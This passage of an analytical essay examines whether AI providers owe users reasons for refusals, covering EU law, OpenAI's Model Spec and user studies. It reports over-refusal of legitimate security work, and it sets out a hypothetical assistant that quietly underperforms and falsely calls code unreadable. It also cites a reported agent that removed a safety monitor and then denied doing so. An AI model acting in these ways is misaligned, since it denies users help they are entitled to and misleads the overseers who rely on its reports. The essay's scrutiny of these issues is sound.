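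The duty applies when a company reduces the visibility of specific content (for instance by removing or demoting it), stops payments, suspends or ends all or part of the service, or suspends or ends an account. Husovec treats this list as exhaustive, so a company that only attaches a warning label to a post probably owes no statement. The company also need not send one if it has no electronic contact details for the user, or if the content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial, which mainly means spam. The duty also excludes orders from national authorities under Article 9 of the Act, which follow separate rules on explanation.

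Here is what an adequate statement might tell the engineer if a provider suspended her account. The wording is invented.

| What Article 17 requires | What the notice might say |
|---|---|
| The type of restriction and, where relevant, its duration and territorial scope | We have suspended your account in all countries for seven days. |
| The facts relied on, including whether the decision followed a report | You uploaded three malware samples on Tuesday. Our own checks found them; nobody reported you. |
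| Any use of automation | An automated system detected the files and imposed the suspension. |
| The law or contract term, and why the content breaches it | Our terms prohibit developing malware, and you asked how to make one sample harder to detect. |
| The ways to challenge the decision | You can complain to us through this form or go to court. |

The statement may identify the person who reported the user only if strictly necessary. An automated system may write the statement, which must be as precise and specific as reasonably possible and clear enough for the user to challenge the decision. On online platforms, the ways to do so include the complaint process under Article 20 and the outside dispute bodies under Article 21.

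Companies can formally comply with such a duty and still leave users unsure why they were restricted. In a complaint about YouTube, the German civil rights organisation GFF alleges that users often can't tell why they lost an account or why a post broke the rules. According to GFF, users who ask for more detail often get none or wait a long time for it, which makes it hard to contest a mistake.

### A suspended account, a removed chat and a refused answer

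The suspended account in the table is a fairly strong case for Article 17. Suspension is on the list, and the engineer's account was suspended because of information she provided. The assistant also stores her chats and files, which supports treating it as a hosting service. OpenAI's *Transparency Report 2025*, published under the DSA, covers ChatGPT's chat interface and search function, and OpenAI's report for 2024 listed account termination among the company's enforcement actions. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) also mentions action against accounts. But reporting these measures doesn't amount to accepting that Article 17 covers every chat.

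Article 17 applies when a company restricts someone because their information is illegal or against its terms, so much depends on the reason the company gives. A provider may restrict the engineer purely as a precaution, as with OpenAI's extra checks or Anthropic's safety margin, without accusing her of anything. It could then argue that it owes her no statement of reasons, which would leave her with a weaker right than a user accused of breaking the rules. A regulator might well reject that argument, because it would let companies escape the duty through careful wording. Prighter's *Due Diligence obligations for a transparent and safe online environment* reproduces the text of Article 17, which applies the duty "regardless of why or how" the company imposed the restriction. But that phrase comes after the requirement of illegality or a breach of terms, and doesn't obviously remove that requirement.

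The removal of a shared chat is an easier case. ChatGPT users can create a link that lets others read a conversation, and OpenAI can disable the link as an enforcement action. The company stores the page at the user's request, and disabling access to it reduces the visibility of a specific item. Although the assistant wrote half of the conversation, the user provides it by choosing to publish it, much as someone who posts a photograph of a newspaper page provides the photograph. If the engineer shared an earlier analysis with colleagues and OpenAI disabled the link because it mistook the analysis for attack instructions, she should get a statement of reasons.

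A refusal to generate an answer probably falls outside Article 17. The engineer's question and file are still in place, and her account works. The missing reply is not something she provided, and nobody has hidden it from an audience. Her best argument is that the provider has suspended part of its service because of the file she uploaded. This argument is a stretch for one declined question, but it is more plausible for a seven-day loss of access to a model and perhaps for lasting rerouting to a weaker one, since Husovec's examples of service restrictions include suspending rights on a service and reducing its speed.

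Scholars have focused mostly on illegal material that chatbots produce and much less on answers they withhold, but their arguments also bear on refusals. In *Beyond Intermediaries* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), Bassini and Palumbo explain that the DSA assumes a service that transmits or stores other people's information. Edwards and colleagues note that a chatbot's user supplies only the prompt, and the system generates the rest. If that counts as creating content, the provider looks less like an intermediary and more like a publisher, and the Act may not apply to it. Ershad (2026) also argues that generative AI challenges the line between intermediaries and content creators. Botero Arcila, by contrast, argues that some chatbots already qualify as search engines, because the Act's definition doesn't depend on the format of the results. Bassini and Palumbo would extend the Act to generative AI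 despite the poor fit, mainly so that its risk rules apply to harmful output, but this would do little for users who are refused an answer.

The European Commission settled part of the question for ChatGPT on August 31, 2026, when it designated the service a Very Large Online Search Engine, a category for search services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU (European Commission, *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the 159.1 million people who use ChatGPT's search function are only part of its EU audience. It is unclear whether the Commission, which calls ChatGPT a "hybrid service", will ever designate the chat function separately.

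The designation does not give refused users a right to reasons. Article 17 binds hosting services, and Husovec leaves open whether search engines are hosting services. Even if they are, the obvious recipient of a statement of reasons is the website whose link the search engine removed, not the person searching. Husovec considers a wider reading that would include viewers of removed material, but calls it somewhat unintended.

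However, designation may help users collectively. By January 2027, OpenAI must start assessing and reducing systemic risks from its service, including risks to fundamental rights. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function could be covered by that assessment as a related system, and they expect the Act's data access rules to let approved researchers investigate. Even if the engineer never learns why ChatGPT refused her question, a regulator might therefore learn that it refuses too many legitimate ones.

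### Automated decisions under the GDPR

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, can apply whether or not a company hosts anything. Article 22 restricts solely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. When a contract or the person's consent allows such a decision, the person can still ask for human involvement, give their side and contest the result. Article 15 entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

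In February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union explained what this information must contain, in a case about the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria (C-203/22). A mobile phone operator had denied a woman, CK, a €10-a-month contract because the company's automated assessment rated her a poor credit risk. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting" and claimed that the rest was a trade secret. An Austrian court ruled that this was not enough. When CK tried to enforce the ruling, the City Council of Vienna decided that the company had already met its obligation, so she went back to court. That court noticed that the information she had received showed her credit to be very good, which was hard to reconcile with the refusal.

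The Court of Justice held that CK could require an explanation of the procedure and principles that the company had actually applied to her data. A complex formula or a description of every step would not be enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result could be enough. If the company thinks the explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which balances the interests and decides how much she may see. Austrian law could not rule out access in advance whenever a trade secret was at risk.

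For the engineer, an explanation of this kind might be that the assistant would have answered her question if she hadn't attached the program. She could understand that and act on it. To claim such an explanation under the GDPR, she would have to show that the decision used her personal data. A classifier that scores only the contents of a malware file arguably doesn't profile her, but one that draws on her account's history does. She would also have to show a significant effect. Losing an afternoon probably isn't one, but losing an account she needs for work may well be. The Court was not asked whether a €10 phone contract meets that standard, so CK's success supports her claim only slightly.

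The procedure for handling secrets may be more useful to her than the right itself. Like a special advocate, a regulator can see what the affected person can't. The Court was concerned with trade secrets and third parties' data, but the same procedure could let a provider hide its detection methods from attackers and still have someone outside the company check its explanation.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

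The EU's AI Act includes an express right to an explanation, but the engineer could not use it. According to Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86*, when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects, a person can ask for a clear and meaningful account of the decision's main elements and of the part a high-risk AI system played in it. The request goes to the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, not to the company that built it.

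The right applies to systems listed in the Act's Annex III, which covers uses in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services. If an employer rejects an applicant with the help of a listed system, the applicant could demand an explanation from the employer. A general-purpose assistant that won't analyse malware for a paying customer doesn't fit any of those categories.

Even for job applicants, the right may have little practical effect yet. Article 86 has applied since August 2, 2026, when most of the Act took effect. But a law amending the Act, the AI Omnibus, postponed the rules for classifying Annex III systems as high-risk until December 2, 2027, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* explains. The amending text on EUR-Lex does not change Article 86, so the right is in force, but it probably covers little until the classification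 rules apply.

### What reasons can do without a court

A user who is refused once usually has no legal right to reasons, so the case for giving reasons has to rest on what they achieve when the law doesn't require them.

One purpose of giving reasons is to guide the person's next attempt, and it applies almost completely to AI assistants. The Lords in *Porter* wanted a disappointed developer to be able to judge the prospects of a different application. A reason can likewise help the engineer plan her next request, and she can find out whether it was useful by trying again, without needing a judge.

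The argument from respect also applies here, provided that the reason given is honest, and even a stock message can be honest. Daly's idea of responding to people as rational beings applies less well at first, because the user has made no argument for the provider to answer when the classifier stops her. It applies much better once she writes back to explain what the file is.

Whether giving reasons improves a decision depends on who has to give them and when. If software attaches an explanation after a classifier has assigned its score, the explanation can't make the score more accurate. A model that writes out its reasons before refusing might catch a mistake, but the reasoning might also lead to one. Requiring reasons is more likely to improve the decisions of the people who set the policy. If they have to publish a reason for blocking a whole category of security work, they may notice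 that the reason justifies blocking only part of it.

To challenge a decision, a person most needs a court, or someone else with the power to overrule the provider. The prisoners in *Doody* needed reasons because a judge could act on them. The engineer can complain, cancel her subscription or talk to a journalist, but the provider can ignore all three. A court can also test whether the stated reason is the real one. CK held a document that made her look creditworthy, and judges found the mismatch by comparing it with the assessment that had lost her the contract. If a provider tells the engineer that her file resembled an attack tool, she has to trust that this was the real reason.

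## What must the user be told, and what may be kept back?

Even an honest reason can leave out most of what the engineer needs. A provider giving complete notice would tell her that it withheld something, which rule it applied, why that rule exists, why the rule covers her request, and what she can do next. The provider may sometimes have good grounds for telling her less.

### The engineer's notice, one sentence at a time

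The table builds a complete notice for her blocked file. The wording is invented.

| Part of the notice | What she reads | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| The missing reply | We stopped this reply before it reached you. | She knows the assistant didn't crash, and can look for help elsewhere. |
| The rule | An automated check limits help with malicious software. It also stops some requests that our policies allow. | She knows which topic is sensitive, and that nobody has accused her of anything. |
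| The reason for the rule | A few people use these analyses to attack others, and we can't tell them apart from defenders. | She can judge whether the rule makes sense and argue against it. |
| The trigger | The check reacted to the program you uploaded, not to your question. | She can stop rewording the question. |
| The next step | You can describe what the program does in your own words, or apply for verification. | She can get on with the job. |

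If she could have only two of these, she would probably choose the missing reply and the next step, because she has a suspicious program on a laptop to deal with. The other three matter more to someone who hits the same block every week or thinks the rule is wrong.

The rule is the easiest part of the notice to get wrong. A short, familiar notice saying that she had broken the provider's policies would be false under rules like Anthropic's, because the safety margin built into the classifier stopped her.

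A user who sees one of OpenAI's notices, "This content can't be shown", learns only that something is missing. OpenAI explains on a help page what sets off its extra checks and how to narrow a request. The engineer would have to find that page herself, and she still wouldn't learn whether her file or her recent activity had caused the block.

### What OpenAI's rules promise

OpenAI rewrote its Model Spec on October 29, 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that the new version is organised around five values, one of which is honesty and transparency. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared it with the previous version and found that the "red-line principles", OpenAI's highest-level commitments, were unchanged and that the model ranks conflicting instructions in essentially the same order.

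As part of those commitments, OpenAI promises in the October 2025 version to give users of ChatGPT and its other consumer products transparency into "the important rules and reasons" behind its models' behaviour. It keeps this promise mainly by publishing the Spec. It also commits to further transparency when it adapts a model's behaviour significantly, for instance to comply with local law or through system messages, which are instructions that OpenAI adds to a conversation and that users typically don't see.

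The promise covers the rule and the reason for it, but not why a rule was applied to a particular request. It also applies only to OpenAI's own consumer products. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to be equally open but does not require it. If the engineer's assistant came from a security vendor that had built it on an OpenAI model, the vendor could keep its rules secret. OpenAI answers that users can always get a transparent experience from its own products, but that doesn't help someone whose employer has bought the vendor's assistant.

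For individual replies, the 2025 version instructed the assistant to say explicitly when it could not fulfil an instruction, and then to attempt whatever remained. The assistant could keep the contents of confidential instructions private, but it was not to mislead users by quietly applying hidden ones. A flat refusal is enough when malice is evident, which it isn't in the engineer's message. In one of the Spec's examples, the assistant refuses in a single sentence to write a sexual story about a high-school pupil, and gives no reason or alternative. Leaving out the reason seems to harm no one, since it is obvious.

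Two other rules limit what she can get by talking to the assistant. It should not question users about their intent when deciding whether to refuse, so she has to volunteer her explanation. It should also generally decline to argue about how higher-ranking instructions apply to what it is doing, so that people can't talk it out of its rules. It can give her a reason, but if she thinks the reason is bad, she will have to take that up with someone at the company.

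The Spec's examples are sometimes less open than its principles. When a user asks a recipe app for sports news, the recommended reply is that the assistant's "area of expertise" is recipes. The underlying model can presumably discuss sport, and the real reason is that the developer told it to stick to food. In another example, a pupil demands the full solution to an algebra problem from a tutoring assistant whose developer allows only hints. The assistant suggests solving it together and asks a question. It doesn't mention that it is withholding the answer, though the pupil can see that it hasn't given one. OpenAI seems to accept unannounced restrictions when users can see that something is missing or when the stakes are low.

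The 2026 version goes further on one point. According to Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, users should never have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation, and the model should answer questions about how it used their context fully and correctly. If the model became more guarded because it remembered the engineer's earlier malware work, this rule would entitle her to an explanation when she asked. The rule would not help her if a classifier had used the same history, because the Spec doesn't cover classifiers.

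Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reported OpenAI's concession that its models "do not yet fully reflect" the Spec. *SpecEval* (2025) found the same problem more widely, with significant gaps between the behaviour developers promise and what their models do. Published rulebooks are nonetheless becoming more common, and Microsoft released one in September 2026. They at least give users a standard to hold a company to.

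### What silence protects

Giving a reason for a restriction can reveal the information it protects. If an assistant explains that it left out one stage of a procedure because the procedure fails without it, an attacker knows what to look for. Precise reasons can also help people revise a blocked request until it gets through, because each refusal tells them what to change.

Both worries are mainly about the trigger. Naming the topic tells an attacker very little, because providers already publish which topics they restrict. When a request fails, OpenAI's help page even advises the user to focus on a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details that the task doesn't need. Attackers can read this advice too, but OpenAI presumably judged that it was worth more to honest users. OpenAI also warns that rewording a request does not change whether it is allowed.

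Some invented figures show why the level of detail matters. Suppose that naming the topic saves each of the 9,990 honest senders ten minutes, or 1,665 hours in all, but raises each of the ten attackers' chances of getting through by one percentage point, which means 0.1 extra attacks. If an attack does its victim harm equivalent to 5,000 lost hours, as in the earlier example, the added harm is 500 hours, so naming the topic is worth it. Now suppose the notice also names the exact feature of the program that raised its score. Honest senders save another half an hour each, or 4,995 hours, but each attacker's chances rise by 20 points. The two extra attacks that result do 10,000 hours of harm, so the provider should not disclose the feature.

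The line between what to disclose and what to withhold would move if the figures were different. But detail about the trigger is probably always most useful to someone who intends to keep trying, and an engineer with one file usually doesn't need that much of it. She mainly needs to know that the program, not her question, caused the block. Courts make governments disclose roughly this kind of gist in secret-evidence cases.

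Secrecy is also a fairly weak defence on its own, because someone can change a request and see whether the block goes away, however vague the notice is. A vague notice does slow that person down, especially if the provider also limits repeated attempts, but it slows honest users down too.

A provider should almost never keep the reason for the rule secret. Telling users that "a few people would use this to attack others" gives attackers no new information. A provider might want to hide the user's next step if it were a loophole, but it would be better to close the loophole. OpenAI tells Codex users that its GPT-5.6 Luna model doesn't use the extra check that delayed them. It can do this safely because Luna is less capable and other safeguards still apply.

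### Reasons that are false or beside the point

When a cashier says "I can't sell you that", everybody understands that the shop doesn't allow it. An assistant's "I can't" is more confusing, because there are many things it really is unable to do. If the engineer reads "I can't analyse this file", she may conclude that the upload failed or the format isn't supported, and spend an hour converting the file. "I'm not allowed to analyse this file" is about as short, and she would know from it that a rule is the obstacle. OpenAI's own model replies use "can't" for refusals, although the company added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" to the Spec in August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026).

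Outright claims of inability seem to be rare. Li and colleagues sorted refusals from 16 models by the reason each gave. The models came from six families, including Google's, Meta's and xAI's. About 70% of the refusals gave an ethical reason, 23% gave no reason, 6% cited the provider's rules and 1% claimed that the model was unable to do the task. A plain "I can't help with that" would presumably count as giving no reason. Three older models, GPT-4o and two versions of Llama 3.1, mostly refused without giving a reason, so newer models give reasons more often.

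Li and colleagues are wary of a model pointing to its rules when it refuses, because this shifts responsibility for the refusal onto someone else. But pointing to the rules would be the most accurate answer to give the engineer, because there is nothing wrong with wanting to know what a suspicious program does, and the provider that set the rule is responsible for the refusal.

An assistant can also give a different kind of false reason when a classifier blocks its reply and the user asks what happened. The model may have no access to the classifier's score but still produce a fluent explanation, perhaps that the program looked like ransomware. The engineer couldn't know that this was a guess, and she might warn her firm about ransomware. An honest reply would be that an automated system stopped the answer and that the model can't see why. As Cornelißen explains, the 2026 Spec similarly bars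 the model from claiming to have stored or deleted something when it doesn't know whether it has. Extending that rule to blocked replies would be a small step, and the provider could make it easier to follow by giving the model a short, accurate description of the block.

A chatbot can accurately explain the danger of a request and still insult the user. Zappavigna (2025), in *‘I’m sorry Dave, I’m afraid I can’t do that’*, analysed the language of chatbots' refusals and found that even those that began contritely tended to turn into moral instruction about what was "important" and "not appropriate". Apologies have since largely disappeared from OpenAI and Anthropic models, which Li and colleagues found apologised in more than 90% of their refusals in early 2024 but in only 0 to 4% by early 2026. Neither company's newer models consistently made up for this with other signs of goodwill. Li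 and colleagues don't know whether the companies wanted more decisive refusals or whether the change was a side effect of training for something else.

A sympathetic refusal can also insult the user. When a user asked where to stab someone to paralyse them, Claude Sonnet 3.7 refused and encouraged the user to see a mental health professional if they were having thoughts of harming others. That may be good advice for someone who intends harm, but a crime novelist who asked the same question would get the same advice and might reasonably resent it.

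However, Li and colleagues count any appeal to harm or illegality as an ethical reason, so the 70% figure would include civil explanations of why a rule exists and does not measure moralising. They recorded disapproval of the request separately and found it common. All 200 of their prompts were harmful, so the study can't show how often models lecture people like the engineer, and the researchers did not ask any users how the refusals made them feel.

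The model can mention harm to others, then, since that is the real reason for the restriction, but it shouldn't attribute a harmful purpose to the person asking. Almost nobody who sends the engineer's message has such a purpose, so an accusation would nearly always be false. The model can instead say that some people misuse this kind of analysis, which is true whoever reads it.

### Rerouting and the wording of notices

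When a provider reroutes a request, the user still gets an answer that looks complete and may not notice that a weaker model wrote it. In October 2025, OpenAI was sending the parts of ChatGPT conversations that showed signs of acute distress to a different model, and said ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked". That informs only users who already suspect a switch. Anthropic's labels on rerouted replies are better in this respect because users don't have to ask.

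When a request in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, looks risky and triggers an extra check, the user may be able to wait for the check to finish or retry with Luna, a weaker model. OpenAI states that Codex "will not silently switch models through this control". That promise covers only this control, not what other systems might do. But a user who chooses Luna at least knows why the answer is worse.

The notices have also changed. The older wording, which some versions of the apps still use, reads "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk". It sounds like an accusation, but it identifies the topic that caused the trouble and shows that more than one conversation was involved. The newer notice begins "This request requires additional safety checks, which can take extra time" and then offers the faster model. It is more polite and includes a next step, but it no longer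 identifies the topic.

The newer wording can also mislead. After a run of risky-looking activity, OpenAI may check every request from an account. An engineer who asked for help sorting a spreadsheet could then read that "this request" needed a safety check, when the cause was the malware she had analysed the week before. She might waste time wondering what was wrong with the spreadsheet. A notice saying "Recent activity on your account means that replies may take longer" would be more accurate and would hardly help an attacker.

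*Improving transparency around automated Cyber Abuse enforcement*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, clearly shows the problem with telling users too little. The developer had used Codex to build a tool for exporting account records from his company's own platform, and the tool worked. About a day later, he received an automated warning for cyber abuse. He appealed and lost, and by his account the response did not identify the prompt, the section of the policy or the behaviour to avoid in future. Exports, backups and account management are routine work, so he didn't know what he could safely ask for next.

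This is one person's account, and OpenAI may have had reasons he didn't see. But he asked only which conversation had triggered the warning, which section of the policy applied and, briefly, what behaviour had led to the classification. The first two would reveal little about how detection works. A later reply in the thread called this useful feedback and promised to share the suggestion with the team, but gave no timeline.

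### Help withheld without a word

Suppose the assistant does analyse the engineer's file. The program can restart itself in three ways after someone removes it, but the assistant describes only two, to be cautious. She deals with both and gives the laptop back to her colleague. An open refusal would have delayed her by an afternoon. Because the assistant didn't say it had left something out, the malware is still running and everyone believes it is gone. Telling her that the list was incomplete would have prevented this.

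Replacing flat refusals with safe completions could make replies around safety boundaries less transparent, although OpenAI expected it to make them more transparent and more helpful. Partial answers are harder to recognise than refusals, and a grader who doesn't notice what is missing may give a high score to a reply in which the gap is well hidden. How users rate partial answers is a separate question, because a user who is happy with a reply may not know what it left out.

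Li and colleagues found that 90% of refusals stated openly that the model would not do what the user had asked, while the other 10% left the user to work it out. This bluntness helps users who need to know whether they have been refused, though Li and colleagues present it partly as a lack of tact. They also noticed that replies often don't do what they announce. Some declare a refusal and then supply the material, and others agree to help and then withhold it. The researchers therefore judged each reply by what it delivered.

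A model can also hold back when nobody at the provider decided it should. Suppose the provider's rules allow help with the engineer's file, but training has left the assistant inclined to do worse work on anything that resembles an attack tool. It drops a working line of analysis and reports that the code is too heavily disguised to read. The engineer would probably take this for its best effort and conclude that the program was harder to analyse than it was, whereas an open refusal would at least have sent her to another tool.

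A promise to tell users about withheld help is therefore worth little unless the provider also looks for withholding it didn't intend. Asking the model is not enough. Constantin describes OpenAI's disclosure, in October 2026, that an agent of its own had taken out a safety monitor and afterwards denied it. To find out whether its assistant quietly gives security engineers worse help, a provider would have to give it the same task under different descriptions and compare the results.

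### Is it ever right to hide the gap?

An absolute duty would require a provider to tell users every time it deliberately withholds help, even if it explains nothing else. This is the easiest part of the notice to provide and reveals the least. Without it, the user doesn't know to look elsewhere or complain. The provider also gets no reports of restrictions that nobody has noticed, so it can't easily tell how many honest users it is failing.

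Concealment also makes the assistant's full answers less useful. An open refusal affects only the person who receives it, but if the assistant quietly weakens one reply in a hundred and users can't tell which, they have to check all hundred.

The main argument for concealment is that it wastes an attacker's time. Someone who gets a refusal tries another tool at once, whereas someone who gets a subtly incomplete answer may spend weeks on a plan that can't work. This argument fails for the engineer's message, because the provider would mislead 9,990 people to delay ten. It looks stronger for a small group of senders of whom 99 in 100 mean harm, but an open refusal already denies those 99 the help. Concealment adds only the time they lose before they notice, and it may lead the one honest person, perhaps a researcher testing a defence, to rely on something false.

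If an attacker is working on a deadly pathogen, a sabotaged answer could set them back by weeks and save many lives, which could outweigh one researcher's interest in a truthful reply. But a provider that is nearly certain of a plot has better options. It can refuse openly and refer the case to law enforcement without telling the user, because its duty to disclose that it is withholding help does not require it to disclose an investigation. OpenAI says it may report a case to law enforcement, after human review, if it involves an imminent threat of serious physical harm.

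A harder problem for an absolute duty is that admitting to withholding something can reveal the secret. Suppose a colleague of Dan's asks an assistant with access to their firm's personnel records whether Dan is facing disciplinary action. If the assistant replies that it is withholding something about him, it has more or less answered. In a gentler example from the Spec, a user asks whether the tooth fairy is real, and the recommended reply is evasive because a child may be listening. Saying that it was withholding information about the tooth fairy would spoil the secret as surely as saying no.

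The personnel case has a fairly simple solution, which is to give the same reply whether or not Dan is in trouble. "I don't discuss colleagues' disciplinary records" is true either way, and it tells the person asking not to expect an answer. The tooth fairy can be an exception, because relying on that answer won't lead anyone into a mistake as harmful as leaving malware on a laptop. If a user is likely to rely on the answer, the provider should tell her that it has left something out, or at least that it always leaves certain things out. A warning on a help page that malware analyses may be incomplete would not be enough for the engineer, who needs to see the warning in the analysis before she gives the laptop back.

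## Do explanations make refusals more acceptable to users?

A provider might owe the engineer an honest reason even if hearing it didn't make her feel any better. But companies will give reasons more readily if reasons make refusals more acceptable to users, and experiments suggest that they do. Giving a reason helps less than giving some of the help requested, and its benefit may fade when refusals are frequent. Hardly any of the evidence concerns the reason the engineer would hear, which is that a few other people would misuse the answer.

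### Removed posts on Reddit

The early research comes from social media. *Did You Suspect the Post Would Be Removed?* (Jhaver et al., 2019) surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18% accepted that the removal was appropriate, 37% did not understand why it had happened, and 29% expressed some frustration. Users who had received an explanation or read the community's guidelines were more likely to think the removal was fair and to consider posting again.

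The same year, Jhaver and colleagues studied a sample of 32 million Reddit posts in *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* Users who received explanations for removed posts had lower odds of having later posts removed. Explanations written by human moderators had no significant advantage over those from bots, which is encouraging for companies that have too many refusals to explain by hand.

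Neither study assigned explanations at random, so communities that explain removals may also differ in other ways. The comparison with AI assistants is also imperfect. On Reddit, users typically learn from an explanation which rule they broke and can follow it next time. The engineer broke no rule, so an explanation can't teach her to behave better, though it can help her get her work done.

### Flat refusals, reasons and partial answers

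Experiments with AI assistants can hold the request constant and change only the reply. Wester, Schrills and colleagues (2024), in *As an AI language model, I cannot*, compared four styles of refusal in two studies, one about things the model couldn't do and the other about things policy ruled out. Participants found brief refusals without a reason more frustrating than the other styles, and less useful, appropriate and relevant. They generally liked refusals that diverted them to something else. A next step is also one of the things the engineer most needs from a notice.

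A larger experiment measured how users rate each kind of reply. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, recruited 480 people in the United States and had each person ask four chatbots two questions each. Participants imagined a harmless purpose for one question and a harmful purpose for the other. One question asked for common ways to prevent network intrusions, and the person asking wanted either to protect a company's network or to break into one. Some participants used chatbots that answered when the purpose was harmless and refused when it was harmful, and the rest used chatbots that did the reverse. Participants rated every reply immediately on seven-point scales, which produced 3,840 sets of ratings.

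The table gives the average difference between each kind of refusal and a full answer, in points on those scales.

| Reply | Satisfaction | Ethical appropriateness | Transparency | Frustration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat refusal | −3.45 | −2.36 | −2.63 | +2.85 |
| Refusal with an explanation | −2.68 | −1.45 | −1.10 | +2.31 |
| Refusal with a related alternative | −2.74 | −1.71 | −1.77 | +2.27 |
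| Partial compliance | −1.41 | −0.62 | −0.94 | +1.11 |

Compared with a flat refusal, an explanation raised ratings of transparency by 1.53 points and ethical appropriateness by 0.91, but it raised satisfaction by only 0.77 and reduced frustration by only 0.54. People still didn't have what they came for, but they thought rather better of how the chatbot had treated them. The gains in transparency and ethical appropriateness matter more to the question of what a provider owes its users, because nobody expects an explanation to replace the missing analysis.

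Partial compliance did best on every measure and more than halved the damage of a flat refusal on most of them. But Zheng and colleagues defined it as a reply that seems cooperative, stays vague and doesn't disclose that anything is missing. Participants still rated it slightly more transparent than a refusal that gave reasons. They noticed that they were getting less, though they could not have known exactly what was missing. They rated partial compliance 1.34 points less compliant than a full answer, compared with 4.18 points for a flat refusal. The experiment didn't include a partial answer that acknowledged leaving something out, which might have scored better or worse.

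The imagined purpose made little difference. Whether it was harmful explained 0.04% of the variation in ratings of ethical appropriateness, while the type of reply explained about 22%. This is probably because participants did not fully play the part, rather than because people who want to break into a network judge a chatbot's ethics much as people defending one do. Participants who only pretended to have a harmful purpose lost nothing when the chatbot refused, and Zheng and colleagues could not confirm that people stayed in role.

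The reasons given in this study are the closest in these experiments to what the engineer might hear. GPT-4o wrote the explanations, and the sample explanation in its instructions was that the information "could potentially enable harmful activities". However, the researchers deliberately chose questions that sound innocent, such as "How do vaccines work?" and one about the benefits of a balanced diet. Refusing to discuss a balanced diet because someone might misuse the answer is a bad policy, and participants who disliked that explanation were right to. The ratings might therefore understate how well a reason works when the danger is real.

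### Votes on real requests

Pasch's study of Chatbot Arena has the advantage that people typed their own requests. Pasch measured how often users preferred each kind of reply to its rival, counting ties separately. Ordinary answers won 36% of the time. Technical refusals, in which a model said it lacked the ability or information to answer, won 16%. Ethical refusals, a category that covers safety, legality and appropriateness, won 8% overall and 4% against ordinary answers.

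Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered a reply's chance of winning by 37 percentage points and a technical refusal by 21, after accounting for which models were competing and for features such as reply length. Ethical refusals may have done worse because people take them as a judgement on themselves, while they take technical refusals only as information about the machine.

But users receive the two kinds of refusal in response to different requests. If a model says it can't look up today's gold price, and its rival quotes a price without being able to look it up either, the refusal may well be the better reply. But a user who asks for a dark joke wants the one the rival writes, not a refusal. The gap therefore doesn't prove that the same user, refused the same thing, would rather hear "I'm unable to" than "this could harm someone".

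Users were more forgiving of refusals when they could probably see the reason for themselves. Pasch ran the prompts behind the ethical refusals through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flagged 30% of them as potentially unsafe. Refusals of those prompts won 11% of the time, compared with 7% for the rest, which included jokes and questions about cheating in video games. Refusals of prompts that the tool classed as illicit won 15% of the time. That is still less than half the rate for ordinary answers, so most of the penalty remained even when the reason was obvious. The engineer might react more like someone asking about video games than like someone asking for something illegal, because studying malware is an ordinary part of her job.

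Among ethical refusals, a one-standard-deviation increase in length also went with a win rate nine points higher, and closer similarity to the wording of the prompt went with a rate 1.6 points higher. Longer refusals have more room for reasons, alternatives and courtesies, and Pasch's measures can't separate these. Replies that raised an ethical concern but attempted the task anyway won 27% of the time against ordinary answers. Users apparently tolerated warnings fairly well and mostly minded losing the help.

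### When refusals keep coming

A security engineer may be blocked every week, and after a few months she may find an explanation irritating even if it satisfied her at first. In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested repeated refusals over a short session. Each of their 599 participants read replies to 18 general questions on subjects such as health, law and finance. The assistant refused zero, two or four of the questions, depending on the group, and either gave a reason every time or never did. Some of the remaining replies were correct and others were deliberately false.

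Explanations raised satisfaction with refusals from 1.23 to 1.91 on a five-point scale when people received two refusals. When they received four, satisfaction rose from 1.24 to 1.41, which was not a statistically significant increase. Without explanations, satisfaction was close to the bottom of the scale whether people received two refusals or four.

Nahar and colleagues conclude that explanations can't make up for refusing too often. But their assistant had only two stock reasons, that it hadn't found enough relevant information or that the information conflicted. People who were refused four times therefore got each reason twice, and they may have tired of the repeated sentences more than of the refusals. The difference matters because a provider would have to change what it blocks to refuse less often, but it could write more specific explanations under its existing policy.

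Two other results are more encouraging. At the end of the session, participants who had received explanations viewed AI refusals in general less negatively, and the number of refusals did not significantly affect this view. Overall ratings of the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, including the one that met no refusals. Participants who disliked a refusal evidently didn't reject the assistant as a whole, at least after about 15 minutes of use with nothing at stake.

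Security work may involve refusals about as often as Nahar and colleagues' experiment did, where groups met refusals 11% and 22% of the time. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a sanctioned competition in defending computer systems, where every request had a legitimate purpose. Three models refused 12.2% of the requests overall, and the most safety-focused of them refused 19.5%. The tasks and reasons were too different for a close comparison, but an engineer who uses a cautious model could be near the point where a stock explanation stops helping.

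### What refused users say about reasons

Interviews give a better idea of what people object to. For *Beyond the Single Turn*, Tang, Qian and colleagues (2026) surveyed 32 people who use AI for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. One user had told an assistant that a single drink now made him tired. It replied that it couldn't give medical advice and that he should speak to a doctor. He found this infantilising because he knew that doctors existed. He accepted that companies have to build in some safeguards but, much like the engineer, objected that "most people who use the model aren't trying to prompt engineer it", meaning to manipulate it with clever wording.

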